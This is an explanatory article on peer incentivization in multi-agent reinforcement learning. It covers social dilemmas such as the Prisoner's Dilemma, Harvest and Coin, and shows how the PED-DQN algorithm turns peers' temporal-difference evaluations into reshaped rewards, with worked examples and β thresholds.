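# Peer evaluations as rewards for cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

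## What problem are peer evaluations meant to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually has its own reward, a number that the environment returns after every action, and learns to maximise its total. In many tasks this leaves all the agents with less reward than they could have had. Peer evaluation is one remedy. After an event, an agent sends its neighbours a number measuring how much better or worse than expected the event was for it, and the neighbours add that number to their own rewards before learning from them. Peer evaluation belongs to a wider family of methods, called peer incentivization, in which agents reward or penalise one another during learning.

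### How a single agent learns

At every step, an agent gets an observation, picks an action and receives a reward. A cleaning robot might observe the patch of floor ahead of it, turn left, and receive 1 if it picks up dirt and 0 if not. The rule it uses to choose actions based on observations is its policy. Later rewards count for less, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

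The Q-value of an action, written Q(o, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a on seeing observation o and sticks to its policy afterwards. If turning left earns nothing now but leads to dirt on the next step, and there is nothing to collect after that, the Q-value of turning left is 0.9. An agent with the right Q-values could simply take the action with the highest one. It starts without them and has to estimate. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, the agent compares its estimate after each step with what actually happened. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

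δ = r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the robot valued turning left at 0.5, receives a reward of 0, and now stands in front of dirt that it values at 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the step went better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot then raises its estimate by a tenth of the error, from 0.5 to 0.54.

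A table of such estimates works for a toy problem but not for camera images, because there are far too many possible images to list. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs one Q-value per action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built one for video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent stored its past steps and trained on random samples of them (experience replay). It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally took a random one so that it kept trying actions with low estimates.

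### Several agents, each learning alone

When several agents share an environment, what happens next depends on what all of them do. The usual formal model is a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward function and, in most versions, sees only part of the situation. One could treat the whole group as a single agent that chooses a joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so twelve agents with eight actions each have nearly 69 billion. Independent learning takes less computation, because each agent runs its own Q-learning on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Du and colleagues trace this idea to work by Tan in 1993. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) is a free textbook on the field.

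When several agents learn at once, though, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. For example, suppose two robots meet at a narrow door. Robot A learns to go first because robot B happens to wait. Meanwhile, B finds that waiting slows it down, and starts to go first as well. A's high estimate for going first is now wrong, although nothing about the door or A has changed. The proofs that Q-learning finds the right values assume that the odds of each outcome in a given situation stay fixed, and with several learners they don't. Experience replay makes this worse, as Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A's store of past steps is full of ones on which B waited, and A keeps training on them. Earlier researchers had either kept only a short store of recent steps or done without one.

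Independent learners often converge on stable behavior eventually, but that behavior can be bad for all of them, even in a two-player game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. Agent 1's reward stands first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

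Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability p. Agent 1 then gets 3p on average from cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use the same payoffs in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and distinguish two motives for defecting, both of which are present in this game. One is greed, since agent 1 gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and the other is fear, since it gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector.

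An independent Q-learner estimates those two averages from its own experience, finds that defecting has the higher one, and defects more and more. Its partner does the same. As p falls towards zero on both sides, the estimates approach 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and each agent ends up receiving 1. Taking future rewards into account doesn't help if the same situation comes back every round, because the discounted future is then the same after either action. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), who introduced the algorithm PED-DQN in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, found that two such learners learned to defect on these payoffs.

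Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, is 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly.

When the game repeats without end and players can react to earlier rounds, there are infinitely many equilibria, as Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. One is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But always defecting is also an equilibrium. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) found that even in a version with one round of memory,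 it can attract learners more strongly than the equilibria that sustain cooperation. Selfish learners therefore have no dependable way of reaching the good outcomes, even though they exist.

### Harvest and Coin

Few real situations offer an action labelled "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation is a property of a whole policy, and they proposed a test for games that run over many steps. Policies classed as cooperative or defecting play each other, and their average total rewards go in a table like the one above. If the table is a social dilemma, the game is a *sequential* social dilemma. Two such games appear often in research on peer incentives.

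*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced Harvest under the name "commons game". Agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. Once the agents have picked a patch bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Agents cooperate by leaving apples they could have taken, but an agent that does this alone mostly leaves them for others to take.

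A single DQN agent alone on a small map nearly learned the best sustainable policy, but a group of agents did not. For about 900 episodes, the group became better at picking apples while apples stayed plentiful, and then it began to strip the map. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer pickers at any one time and gave the apples time to regrow. Selfish learners can therefore recover from overharvesting, though this is hardly cooperation.

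In the smaller Coin game, as Lerer and Peysakhovich set it up, two players, each with a colour, move on a 5 × 5 board where coins of either colour appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of the wrong colour therefore gains the player 1 but lowers the pair's total by 1. If both players take every coin they can and half are the wrong colour, gains and losses cancel and each player ends up near zero. In the experiment, agents that trained on their own rewards took every coin in reach and averaged 2 points each per game, which is close to that result.

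The rules vary slightly between papers. For example, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses Coin with two and four agents and Harvest with twelve, and shortens the episodes to 150 and 250 steps.

### Giving everyone the sum

The obvious remedy is to give every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player then gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating earns 2 more whatever the partner does. This also works in the Coin game, where Lerer and Peysakhovich trained both players on the sum. The players took only coins of their own colour and averaged 68 points instead of 2.

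A shared reward is harder to learn from when there are more than two players. Suppose that on one step of a twelve-agent Harvest game, seven agents each pick an apple. Under a shared reward all twelve receive 7, so the five that did nothing get evidence that doing nothing is rewarded. An agent can in principle average this out over many steps, but the more agents there are, the more of its reward has nothing to do with its own action. This is the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues note that it can make some agents complacent over time, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) give it as the reason why simply optimising the group's reward fails, though they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. Some algorithms divide the credit up again. QMIX, a well-known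 one, trains a network that combines the agents' separate Q-values into a value for the team, but it needs a central trainer with access to every agent's observations and actions.

Summing the rewards also erases differences in the agents' priorities. Hostallero and colleagues consider agents that have different owners, or whose designer gave them separate rewards on purpose. They call a task semi-cooperative when its agents have separate rewards but can benefit from cooperating. For example, one drone might carry blood samples and lose reward for every minute of delay, while another carries parcels and loses reward for using its battery. Adding their rewards together makes each drone equally responsible for both jobs, and whichever reward has the larger numbers dominates.

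Hostallero and colleagues' objection to the summed reward holds against using it as a learning signal, because a single total doesn't show how much of it came from each agent's task. They still measure success by social welfare, which is the same sum, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would have done nothing wrong by that measure.

An agent that has learned to maximize the agents' total reward is also easy for selfish agents to exploit. In the Coin game, Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative player scored 58 points less against a selfish opponent than a selfish player would have.

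### Shaping that changes the best policy

Altering an agent's reward to help it learn is an old practice, reward shaping, and much of it aims only at speed. In the classic form, potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

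If a robot has to cross a room, the potential could rise towards the door, so that the robot gets some guidance on the way and not just one reward at the end. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Over a whole run, everything cancels in this way except −Φ(s₀), as long as the run is endless or its final state has potential zero. That remainder depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

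This is the wrong guarantee for a social dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single state, so the bonus is (γ − 1)Φ for every pair of actions. With a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, each agent loses 1, which changes the rewards for mutual cooperation from 3, 3 to 2, 2 and those for mutual defection from 1, 1 to 0, 0. Defecting is still better by 1 because the agent loses the same amount whichever action it chooses.

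Peer incentives have the opposite purpose. Hostallero and colleagues describe their approach as changing the game so that each agent's selfish best response is to cooperate. The environment still gives the *base reward*, and social welfare is still the sum of base rewards, but each agent learns from a *reshaped reward*, which is the base reward plus or minus whatever its peers contribute. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so anything that reliably takes more than 1 off a defector's reward makes cooperating the better choice. It is harder to know when to apply such a penalty in a game like Harvest, where picking an apple may be harmless or ruinous depending on what is left around it.

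Hughes and colleagues made agents compare incomes. Each agent lost reward for earning less than others, with a weight α, and for earning more, with a weight β. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter then gets 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds ¼. But a lone cooperator gets −4α, so mutual defection remains stable alongside mutual cooperation. In Harvest, where agents could fine one another, an aversion to earning less than others raised the group's harvest well above that of selfish learners, even when only one agent in five had it. However, each agent had to see everyone's rewards, and the penalty for earning more applies equally to agents that do harm and agents that are just good at their job.

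### Evaluations from peers

With peer evaluation, the agents affected by an event provide the information. Suppose agent 1 defects on a partner that has come to expect a reward of 3 and now gets 0. Ignoring future rewards, the partner's temporal-difference error is −3. The partner sends this number to agent 1, which adds it to its own reward of 4 and learns from the total of 1, less than the 3 it would have had by cooperating. Nobody had to define defection in advance, and agent 1 never saw its partner's reward. PED-DQN implements this idea with two networks per agent.

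All of this assumes that agents use the signals they receive and send honest ones, and neither is guaranteed in a group with separate owners. An agent could ignore the signals and learn from its base reward alone, earning 4 from partners that the signals still influence to cooperate. It could also send false signals. In Harvest, an agent that reported a heavy loss whenever a neighbour picked an apple might teach the neighbour to stay away, and so have the patch to itself.

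## How does PED-DQN turn peers' evaluations into rewards?

PED-DQN stands for Peer Evaluation-based Dual DQN, where "dual" refers to the two deep Q-networks that every agent trains. Hostallero (2019) proposed the algorithm in a master's thesis, *Inducing cooperation by learning to reshape rewards in semi-cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and published it with colleagues as a conference paper a year later.

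The paper starts from a simple loop. Agents learn the best policies they can for a game, someone checks how well those policies serve the group, the rewards change accordingly, and the agents start again on the changed game. Every round needs a complete training run, and even one is hard in a large task. PED-DQN therefore adjusts the rewards during training. At each step, the agents improve their policies a little against the current reshaped rewards, and those rewards change a little in response to the current policies.

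### The signal

After every step, each agent computes a peer evaluation signal from its own experience and sends it to its peers:

z = r + γ · Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)

This is nearly the temporal-difference error of ordinary Q-learning, where r is the base reward and Q estimates the discounted total of base rewards. It differs only in valuing the next observation by a′, the action the agent's policy would take there, rather than by the best available action.

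The agent's expectations depend on how the others usually behave, so harm that happens every time eventually has little effect on its signal. If a neighbour always takes an agent's apples, the agent's estimates already include the loss, so its signal is close to zero.

The formula subtracts the value of the action taken, Q(o, a), rather than the average value of the situation. Hostallero and colleagues chose this to reduce noise from the agent's own action. Suppose an agent is in a situation worth 2 on average and takes a random exploratory action worth only 0.5. If the outcome is typical for that action, subtracting 0.5 gives a signal of 0. Subtracting 2 would give −1.5, which would penalize the peers for the agent's own random move.

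The paper calls z a "counterfactual evaluation signal", which slightly overstates what it measures, because no term in the formula estimates what would have happened if a particular peer had acted differently. The signal compares one outcome with the usual outcome, and the difference depends on luck as well as the actions of everyone nearby. The agent also sends the same number to all its peers, regardless of which of them caused the difference.

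### From signals to a reshaped reward

Agent i collects the signals from its peer set Kᵢ, the agents whose evaluations count for it, and averages them:

Zᵢ = (1/|Kᵢ|) · Σ zⱼ, summed over the peers j in Kᵢ

It then adds this average to its base reward, which gives the reshaped reward:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ + β · Zᵢ

The weight β sets how much the agent's peers influence it. The agent is an independent learner when β = 0, and the average evaluation counts as much as its own reward when β = 1. Hostallero and colleagues accept that a positive β will sometimes keep an agent from the policy that is best for it alone, because their aim is social welfare.

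A single average of the peers' signals is weak evidence that the agent did something wrong, since the signals may have nothing to do with its action. PED-DQN therefore keeps a separate moving average of Zᵢ for each pair of observation and action. Each new Zᵢ shifts the stored value by a fraction α of the difference between them, and the reshaped reward uses the stored value. If the peers' surprises are unrelated to what the agent does, they average out to the same number for every action, and its preferences don't change. An action that regularly precedes bad surprises gets a lower reshaped reward.

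Dividing by the number of peers can make the reshaped reward favour an action that lowers social welfare. Suppose an action raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers each of its four peers' payoffs by 0.5. Social welfare falls by 1, but the average evaluation is only −0.5, so with β = 1 the action still raises the reshaped reward by 0.5. To match the change in social welfare, the agent would have to weigh the *sum* of its peers' losses, which here means β = 4. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has only one peer, so the division makes no difference.

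### Why each agent has two networks

The Mission DQN learns from the base reward, and its Q-values serve only to compute the signal. The Action DQN learns from the reshaped reward and chooses the agent's actions.

In principle, one network could do both jobs. Hostallero and colleagues built that version for comparison. In one of their pursuit games, its agents learned to save their own energy, while PED-DQN agents learned to hunt together. The researchers suggest that the evaluations an agent received biased the ones it gave, so a poor evaluation early in training could persist to the end.

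An invented example with two agents shows how this can happen. Each agent earns a base reward of 1 at every step, whatever either does. β is 1, and future rewards are ignored. Because of a bad early estimate, agent A keeps sending agent B a signal of +2. B has one network, which learns from the reshaped reward and so learns to predict 1 + 2 = 3. When B evaluates a step, it uses only its base reward, because the peers' signals for that step have not arrived yet. It compares 1 with the predicted 3 and sends A a signal of −2. A's network then learns to predict 1 − 2 = −1. A compares its base reward of 1 with that prediction and sends B a signal of +2, the same as the original error. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, although neither agent has affected the other's base reward. With β below 1 the error fades, and with β above 1 it grows.

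A Mission DQN breaks the circle. Both agents' Mission DQNs learn to expect the base reward of 1, and both signals go to zero.

*Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping* (Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues, 2025) builds on the method but does not keep the separation. It gives each agent a single Q-network and a delayed copy of it, trains that network on reshaped rewards, and computes the evaluations from it. It also adds the average evaluation without a weight, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. The scheme therefore seems open to the same kind of feedback.

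### Training and execution

The Mission DQN has a higher learning rate than the Action DQN. Its estimates depend on how the group currently behaves, so they must be updated quickly as the policies change. If the Action DQN changes slowly, it stays almost fixed while the Mission DQN learns. Hostallero and colleagues took the idea from actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, usually learning faster. They note that the difference in speed is not strictly necessary.

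Both networks also have a target network, a delayed copy that the agent refreshes at fixed intervals. A DQN learns by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. Because the network itself estimates that value, every update would also move the target if there were no delayed copy. PED-DQN also uses the Mission DQN's delayed copy to compute the evaluations, so an agent's signals don't change abruptly with each update.

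Both networks train on samples from the agent's replay memory. Each stored step holds the observation, the action, the base reward, the next observation and the average evaluation Z. The Mission DQN does not use Z, while the Action DQN adds βZ to the base reward when it draws the sample. The stored Z never changes, even if the peers would evaluate the same event differently by the time the agent trains on it. The reward therefore also goes out of date, which adds to the replay problem of independent learners.

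During a warm-up period, the Action DQN trains on the base reward alone, probably because a Mission DQN begins with random weights and its earliest evaluations are meaningless. However, the pseudocode checks how long training has run, not how old a sample is. After the warm-up, the Action DQN therefore adds βZ to the base reward in every sample it draws, including any still in memory that were evaluated in the first steps.

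During training, each agent sends its peers one number per step. It doesn't share its rewards, observations or network weights, and it doesn't need to know the total number of agents. Unlike QMIX, PED-DQN needs no central trainer. After training, the agents stop communicating, and each keeps its Action DQN and picks the action with the highest value. Peers' evaluations then affect an agent's behaviour only through what that network has already learned, so the agents don't penalise a new neighbour that behaves badly. Hostallero and colleagues leave evaluation during execution to future work.

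### One step among three agents

Suppose three agents stand in a row in an orchard. Agent 2, in the middle, can see both others, while agents 1 and 3 can see only agent 2. Each agent's peers are the agents it can see. Agent 2 picks the last apple in a patch that agents 1 and 3 are walking towards, and the patch will not grow back.

Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, with no moving average. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every network assigns a value of 1 to the best action at the next observation, which is 0.9 after discounting, and every agent's policy would choose that action.

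| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward r | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mission DQN's value for the action taken | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Signal sent, z | 0 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 1.6 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 |
| Average received, Z | 0.3 | (−1.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reshaped reward r + βZ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mission DQN's target | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Action DQN's target | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

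Agent 1 had expected more from the patch than agent 3, so agent 1's signal is more negative. Agent 2 adds the average of the two signals to its reward of 1, which leaves 0.2. Its Mission DQN still learns a value of 1.9 for picking the apple, but its Action DQN learns from a target of 1.1.

A single update changes little. Suppose agent 2's Action DQN assigned a value of 1.9 to picking the apple and 1.5 to leaving it, and that each update closes a tenth of the gap to the target. After one update, picking is worth 1.82, so the agent would still pick the apple. If the target stayed at 1.1, the value of picking would fall below 1.5 after seven updates in total. From then on, agent 2 would leave the last apple alone, except when exploring.

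Agent 2 does better than it expected and sends the same positive evaluation to agents 1 and 3, so each gains 0.3 for an event it had no part in. Only repetition can correct this, because if agent 2 does better than expected just as often when agent 1 acts differently, all of agent 1's actions gain equally.

### Where the text and the pseudocode differ

The paper describes the algorithm in equations and again in pseudocode, and they disagree in three places.

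In the equation for the signal, the value of the next observation is the Mission DQN's value for the action that the policy would take there, whereas the pseudocode uses the Mission DQN's highest value for any action. The policy belongs to the Action DQN, so the two values differ exactly where the evaluations have changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose agent 1 has learned to leave the next apple it meets, and its Mission DQN gives leaving the apple a value of 0.6 and taking it a value of 1. Its signal in the orchard is then 0.54 − 2.0 = −1.46 by the equation and −1.1 by the pseudocode.

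Either version can work if the Mission DQN's training matches it. The pseudocode also trains the Mission DQN with a maximum, so the network's estimates assume that the agent will pursue its own base reward from the next step on. Combining those estimates with the equation's signal would be a mistake. In this example, it would lower agent 1's signal by 0.36 whatever the others did, penalizing them for agent 1's own restraint.

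Line 12 of the pseudocode also takes that maximum at the *current* observation, while the equation uses the next one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the training targets a few lines further down use the next observation, and so do Raissouni and colleagues when they restate the signal, with a maximum over the actions available there. Taken literally, line 12 would nearly disable the signal. If agent 1 had just taken its best action, worth 2.0, it would send 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 2.0 = −0.2. Agent 3 would send −0.14 by the same calculation, and agent 2 would keep 0.83 of its reward. The loss of the patch would hardly count, because the formula would leave out what the agents face afterwards.

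Finally, the pseudocode has no moving average and stores each raw Z in the replay memory. In the orchard, if agent 2's stored average had been −0.2 and α were 0.1, the new average would be −0.26 and the reshaped reward 0.74, whereas the raw Z gives 0.2. The difference matters less over many steps, because the Action DQN does the averaging itself. A network that minimises its squared error on many samples settles near their mean, and the mean of r + βZ is the mean of r plus β times the mean of Z. The network more or less has to do this when observations are images, because a table with an entry for every observation and action would be impractically large. A table would work for the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma example, which has one state and two actions. Anyone reimplementing PED-DQN can check all three points against the source code, which the paper links to.

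### Whose evaluations should count

Hostallero and colleagues assume that the designer specifies each agent's peers. If the designer doesn't, they treat all other agents as peers. They warn against making the peer sets too large or too small.

A large peer set makes an action's effect on any one peer harder to detect. Suppose an agent's action leaves one other agent worse off by 3 and affects nobody else. If the victim is its only peer, the average evaluation is −3. With eleven peers, it is −3/11, or about −0.27. If each peer's signal typically varies by 1 for unrelated reasons, independently of the rest, the average of eleven varies by about 0.3, slightly more than the effect the agent has to detect. With the victim alone, the effect is three times the variation. The agent would therefore need about eleven times as many repetitions with eleven peers to detect the effect as reliably. The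 summed reward was hard to learn from because of this same credit assignment problem.

With a small peer set, some of the agents that an action affects don't contribute to the reward for it. Evaluations also don't pass from neighbour to neighbour. If agent 3 sends agent 2 a bad signal, agent 2's Mission DQN doesn't learn from it, so agent 2 doesn't pass it on to agent 1. The signal affects agent 1 only if agent 2 changes its behaviour and this changes agent 1's own rewards. Keeping the Mission DQN separate prevents errors from circulating, but it also prevents useful evaluations from spreading. Hostallero and colleagues say that with very local peer sets, evaluations relevant to everyone may spread too slowly or not at all.

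Hostallero and colleagues recommend choosing peers from the agents that an agent can observe, since it can then connect their evaluations with something it sees. They tested this in a game with eight agents in a ring, where each agent observes the previous actions of its two immediate neighbours and can share gems with them. Agents earned the most base reward when both neighbours were their peers. They earned less when only the left neighbour was a peer, and also when the peers included agents two places away. The result fits the recommendation, but it doesn't show whether the wider set did worse because it was larger or because it included agents whose actions the agent couldn't observe. They leave finding the best peer sets to later studies.

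Choosing peers by observability is convenient, but it sends each evaluation to whoever is nearby when the sender notices a loss. In a game like Harvest, an agent could take all the apples from a patch while nobody is in view. Its peer set would then be empty, and it would keep its full base reward. If another agent later found fewer apples there than it expected, it would send its negative evaluation to the agents it could see then, which might not include the one that took the apples.

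## Why does a peer's evaluation make cooperation pay?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has exactly one peer, and defecting harms that peer in the same step, so an agent cannot defect unnoticed. This makes the game useful for studying how an evaluation changes an agent's preferences. Hostallero and colleagues tested their scheme there with the simplest possible learner, a table with one situation and two actions. They also computed the reshaped reward, which the agents learn from, for every pair of actions, including pairs the trained agents rarely chose.

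### Reconstructing the reshaped payoffs

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's base reward | Agent 1's reshaped reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3.11 | 0.11 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 1.11 | −2.89 |
| defects | defects | 1 | −1.90 | −2.90 |

In base reward, cooperating earns agent 1 one point less than defecting. In reshaped reward it earns two points more, whatever agent 2 does.

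The paper doesn't explain the reshaped rewards in its table, but its equations reproduce them. The last column must be β times agent 2's signal. In a game with only one situation, the future is worth the same after every step, so the signal reduces to agent 2's base reward minus the reward it expected from its own action. All four values in the column follow if β is 1 and agent 2 expects 2.89 when it cooperates and 3.90 when it defects. If both agents cooperate, agent 2 sends 3 − 2.89 = 0.11. If agent 2 cooperates and agent 1 defects, it sends 0 − 2.89 = −2.89. If agent 2 defects, it sends 4 − 3.90 = 0.10 to a cooperator and 1 − 3.90 = −2.90 to a defector.

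The two expectations are also consistent with each other. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p, agent 2 gets 3p on average from cooperating and 1 + 3p from defecting. An expectation of 2.89 implies that p is about 0.963, and 3.90 implies about 0.967. Agent 1 was therefore defecting on roughly 3.5% of steps, which is plausible for an agent that has learned to cooperate but sometimes explores. Similarly, agent 2's reshaped rewards imply that agent 1 expected 2.87 and 3.87, so agent 2 was defecting on about 4.3% of steps. The small difference between the two agents is probably noise in their running estimates.

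### An expectation that the current action can't change

The same reasoning applies to any two-agent game that lasts one step. Write b₂ for the reward that agent 2 expects from its own action. Agent 1's reshaped reward is then

r̂₁ = r₁ + β(r₂ − b₂)

Agent 1's past behaviour helped to form b₂, but b₂ is already fixed when agent 1 acts, so it cancels when agent 1 compares two actions. Their reshaped rewards differ by the difference in agent 1's own reward plus β times the difference in its peer's reward. At β = 1 this is the difference in social welfare, so agent 1 ranks its actions by their effect on the pair's total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always adds 2 to that total, so the reshaped reward for cooperating is 2 higher than for defecting.

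The next table shows how agent 1's reshaped reward changes with agent 2's expectations, again with β = 1. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with agent 1's action first.

| How often agent 2 expects agent 1 to cooperate | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Half the time | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Always | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A partner used to defection sends agent 1 a bonus for cooperating, while a partner used to cooperation sends it a penalty for defecting. Cooperating comes out 2 ahead of defecting in every row. A habitual defector receives signals near zero, but it would still gain just as much by switching to cooperation.

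An agent that ranks its actions by social welfare can still end up with low welfare. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. If both hunt hares, their total is 6. If one switches to the stag, the total falls to 3, so at β = 1 neither will switch, although the total would be 8 if both did. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) excludes such games because it calls a game a social dilemma only if every switch from defecting to cooperating raises the total, whatever the others are doing.

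### How large β has to be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The reshaped reward therefore changes by 3β − 1, where β is the weight on the partner's gain. Cooperating increases the reshaped reward when β exceeds ⅓, so the partner's reward can have less weight than the agent's own.

Willis and colleagues reach the same threshold with a different scheme. Their players agree in advance to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. On these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does when s is below ¾. At s = ¾, a player keeps ¾ of its own reward and receives ¼ of its partner's, so it gives its partner's reward a third as much weight as its own, which corresponds to β = ⅓. In general, β = (1 − s)/s. The conversion applies only to the agents' incentives, because the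 sharing scheme moves actual reward between players, while PED-DQN only changes the number that each agent learns from.

PED-DQN averages the signals when there is more than one peer, which can raise the threshold. Willis and colleagues constructed two three-player versions of the dilemma that show when the averaging matters. In both, cooperating reduces a player's own reward by 1 and gives the other players a total of 3. That benefit is split equally in one version and goes to a single player in the other. If both other players are peers, the average benefit is 1.5 in either version, so β must exceed ⅔. When one player gets the whole benefit, making that player the only peer brings the threshold back to ⅓. When the benefit is split equally, dropping a peer leaves the threshold at ⅔ because the average is still 1.5.

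The threshold can become much higher in a public goods game. Each of n players has one unit of money and can pay it into a fund, which is multiplied by m and divided equally among all n. A contributor gives up 1 and gets m/n back, and every other player also gets m/n. If all the others are peers, contributing changes the reshaped reward by

−1 + m/n + β · m/n

Contributing increases a player's reshaped reward when β exceeds n/m − 1. With eight players (n = 8) and a multiplier of 2 (m = 2), the threshold is 3. A contribution then raises the group's total by 1, but at β = 1 it lowers the contributor's reshaped reward by 0.5. For the reshaped reward to rank actions by social welfare, β would have to be 7, one unit of weight for each peer.

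Analyses of two other schemes give the same threshold after conversion. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, find that players contribute fully when they keep less than m/n of their rewards, which is ¼ here. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead add a fraction of social welfare to every player's payoff. This game requires a fraction of 0.75, which gives a player's own reward a weight of 1.75 and each of the seven others' rewards a weight of 0.75. The others' total weight relative to the player's own is therefore 7 × 0.75/1.75 = 3. Apt and Schäfer require only that *some* equilibrium be socially optimal, which is a weaker condition than cooperation being the best choice whatever the others do. The two conditions coincide here because the effect of a contribution on each player's payoff doesn't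 depend on how much the others contribute.

For games like Harvest, the threshold can't be calculated from a formula, so Willis and colleagues estimated it with learning agents. They first trained seven agents selfishly, then made them share more and more of their rewards. In their version of Harvest, the group collected 208 apples on average at a share equivalent to a β of about 1.2, and 295 at β = 2. At β = 2.4 it collected 540, and sharing more didn't help. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, the threshold was between 2.4 and 3. These agents exchanged rewards rather than surprises and used a different learning algorithm, so the numbers are only a rough guide for PED-DQN. Still, based on these results, a weight of 1 may be too small when each agent averages over six peers.

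Agents that had first learned the game alone, and so had no selfish group habits to undo, learned to cooperate even when they shared slightly less than the estimated threshold. In both games, agents did better at the estimated threshold than with a fully shared reward (β = 6). The researchers suggest that a larger stake in its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions matter.

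### The connection to difference rewards

At β = 1, agent 1's reshaped reward in the two-player game is social welfare minus a number that its action doesn't affect. Rewards of this form are called difference rewards and are much older than PED-DQN. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer consider a designer who must choose a payoff for each member of a group, given a measure G of how well the whole group is doing. They show that the designer can subtract any function of the *other* agents' moves from G, and an agent's move will still raise its payoff exactly when it raises G. Using G itself as every agent's payoff also has this property, but creates the credit assignment problem. A well-chosen subtraction removes much of the noise that other agents add to the payoff.

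One option is to subtract from G the value it would have had if the agent had made some fixed move. With defection as the fixed move, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever its partner does. Another option, which Wolpert and Tumer call the Aristocrat Utility, is to subtract the average of G over the agent's possible moves, weighted by how often it makes each one. An agent that cooperates 96.5% of the time would get 0.07 for cooperating and −1.93 for defecting, again whatever its partner does.

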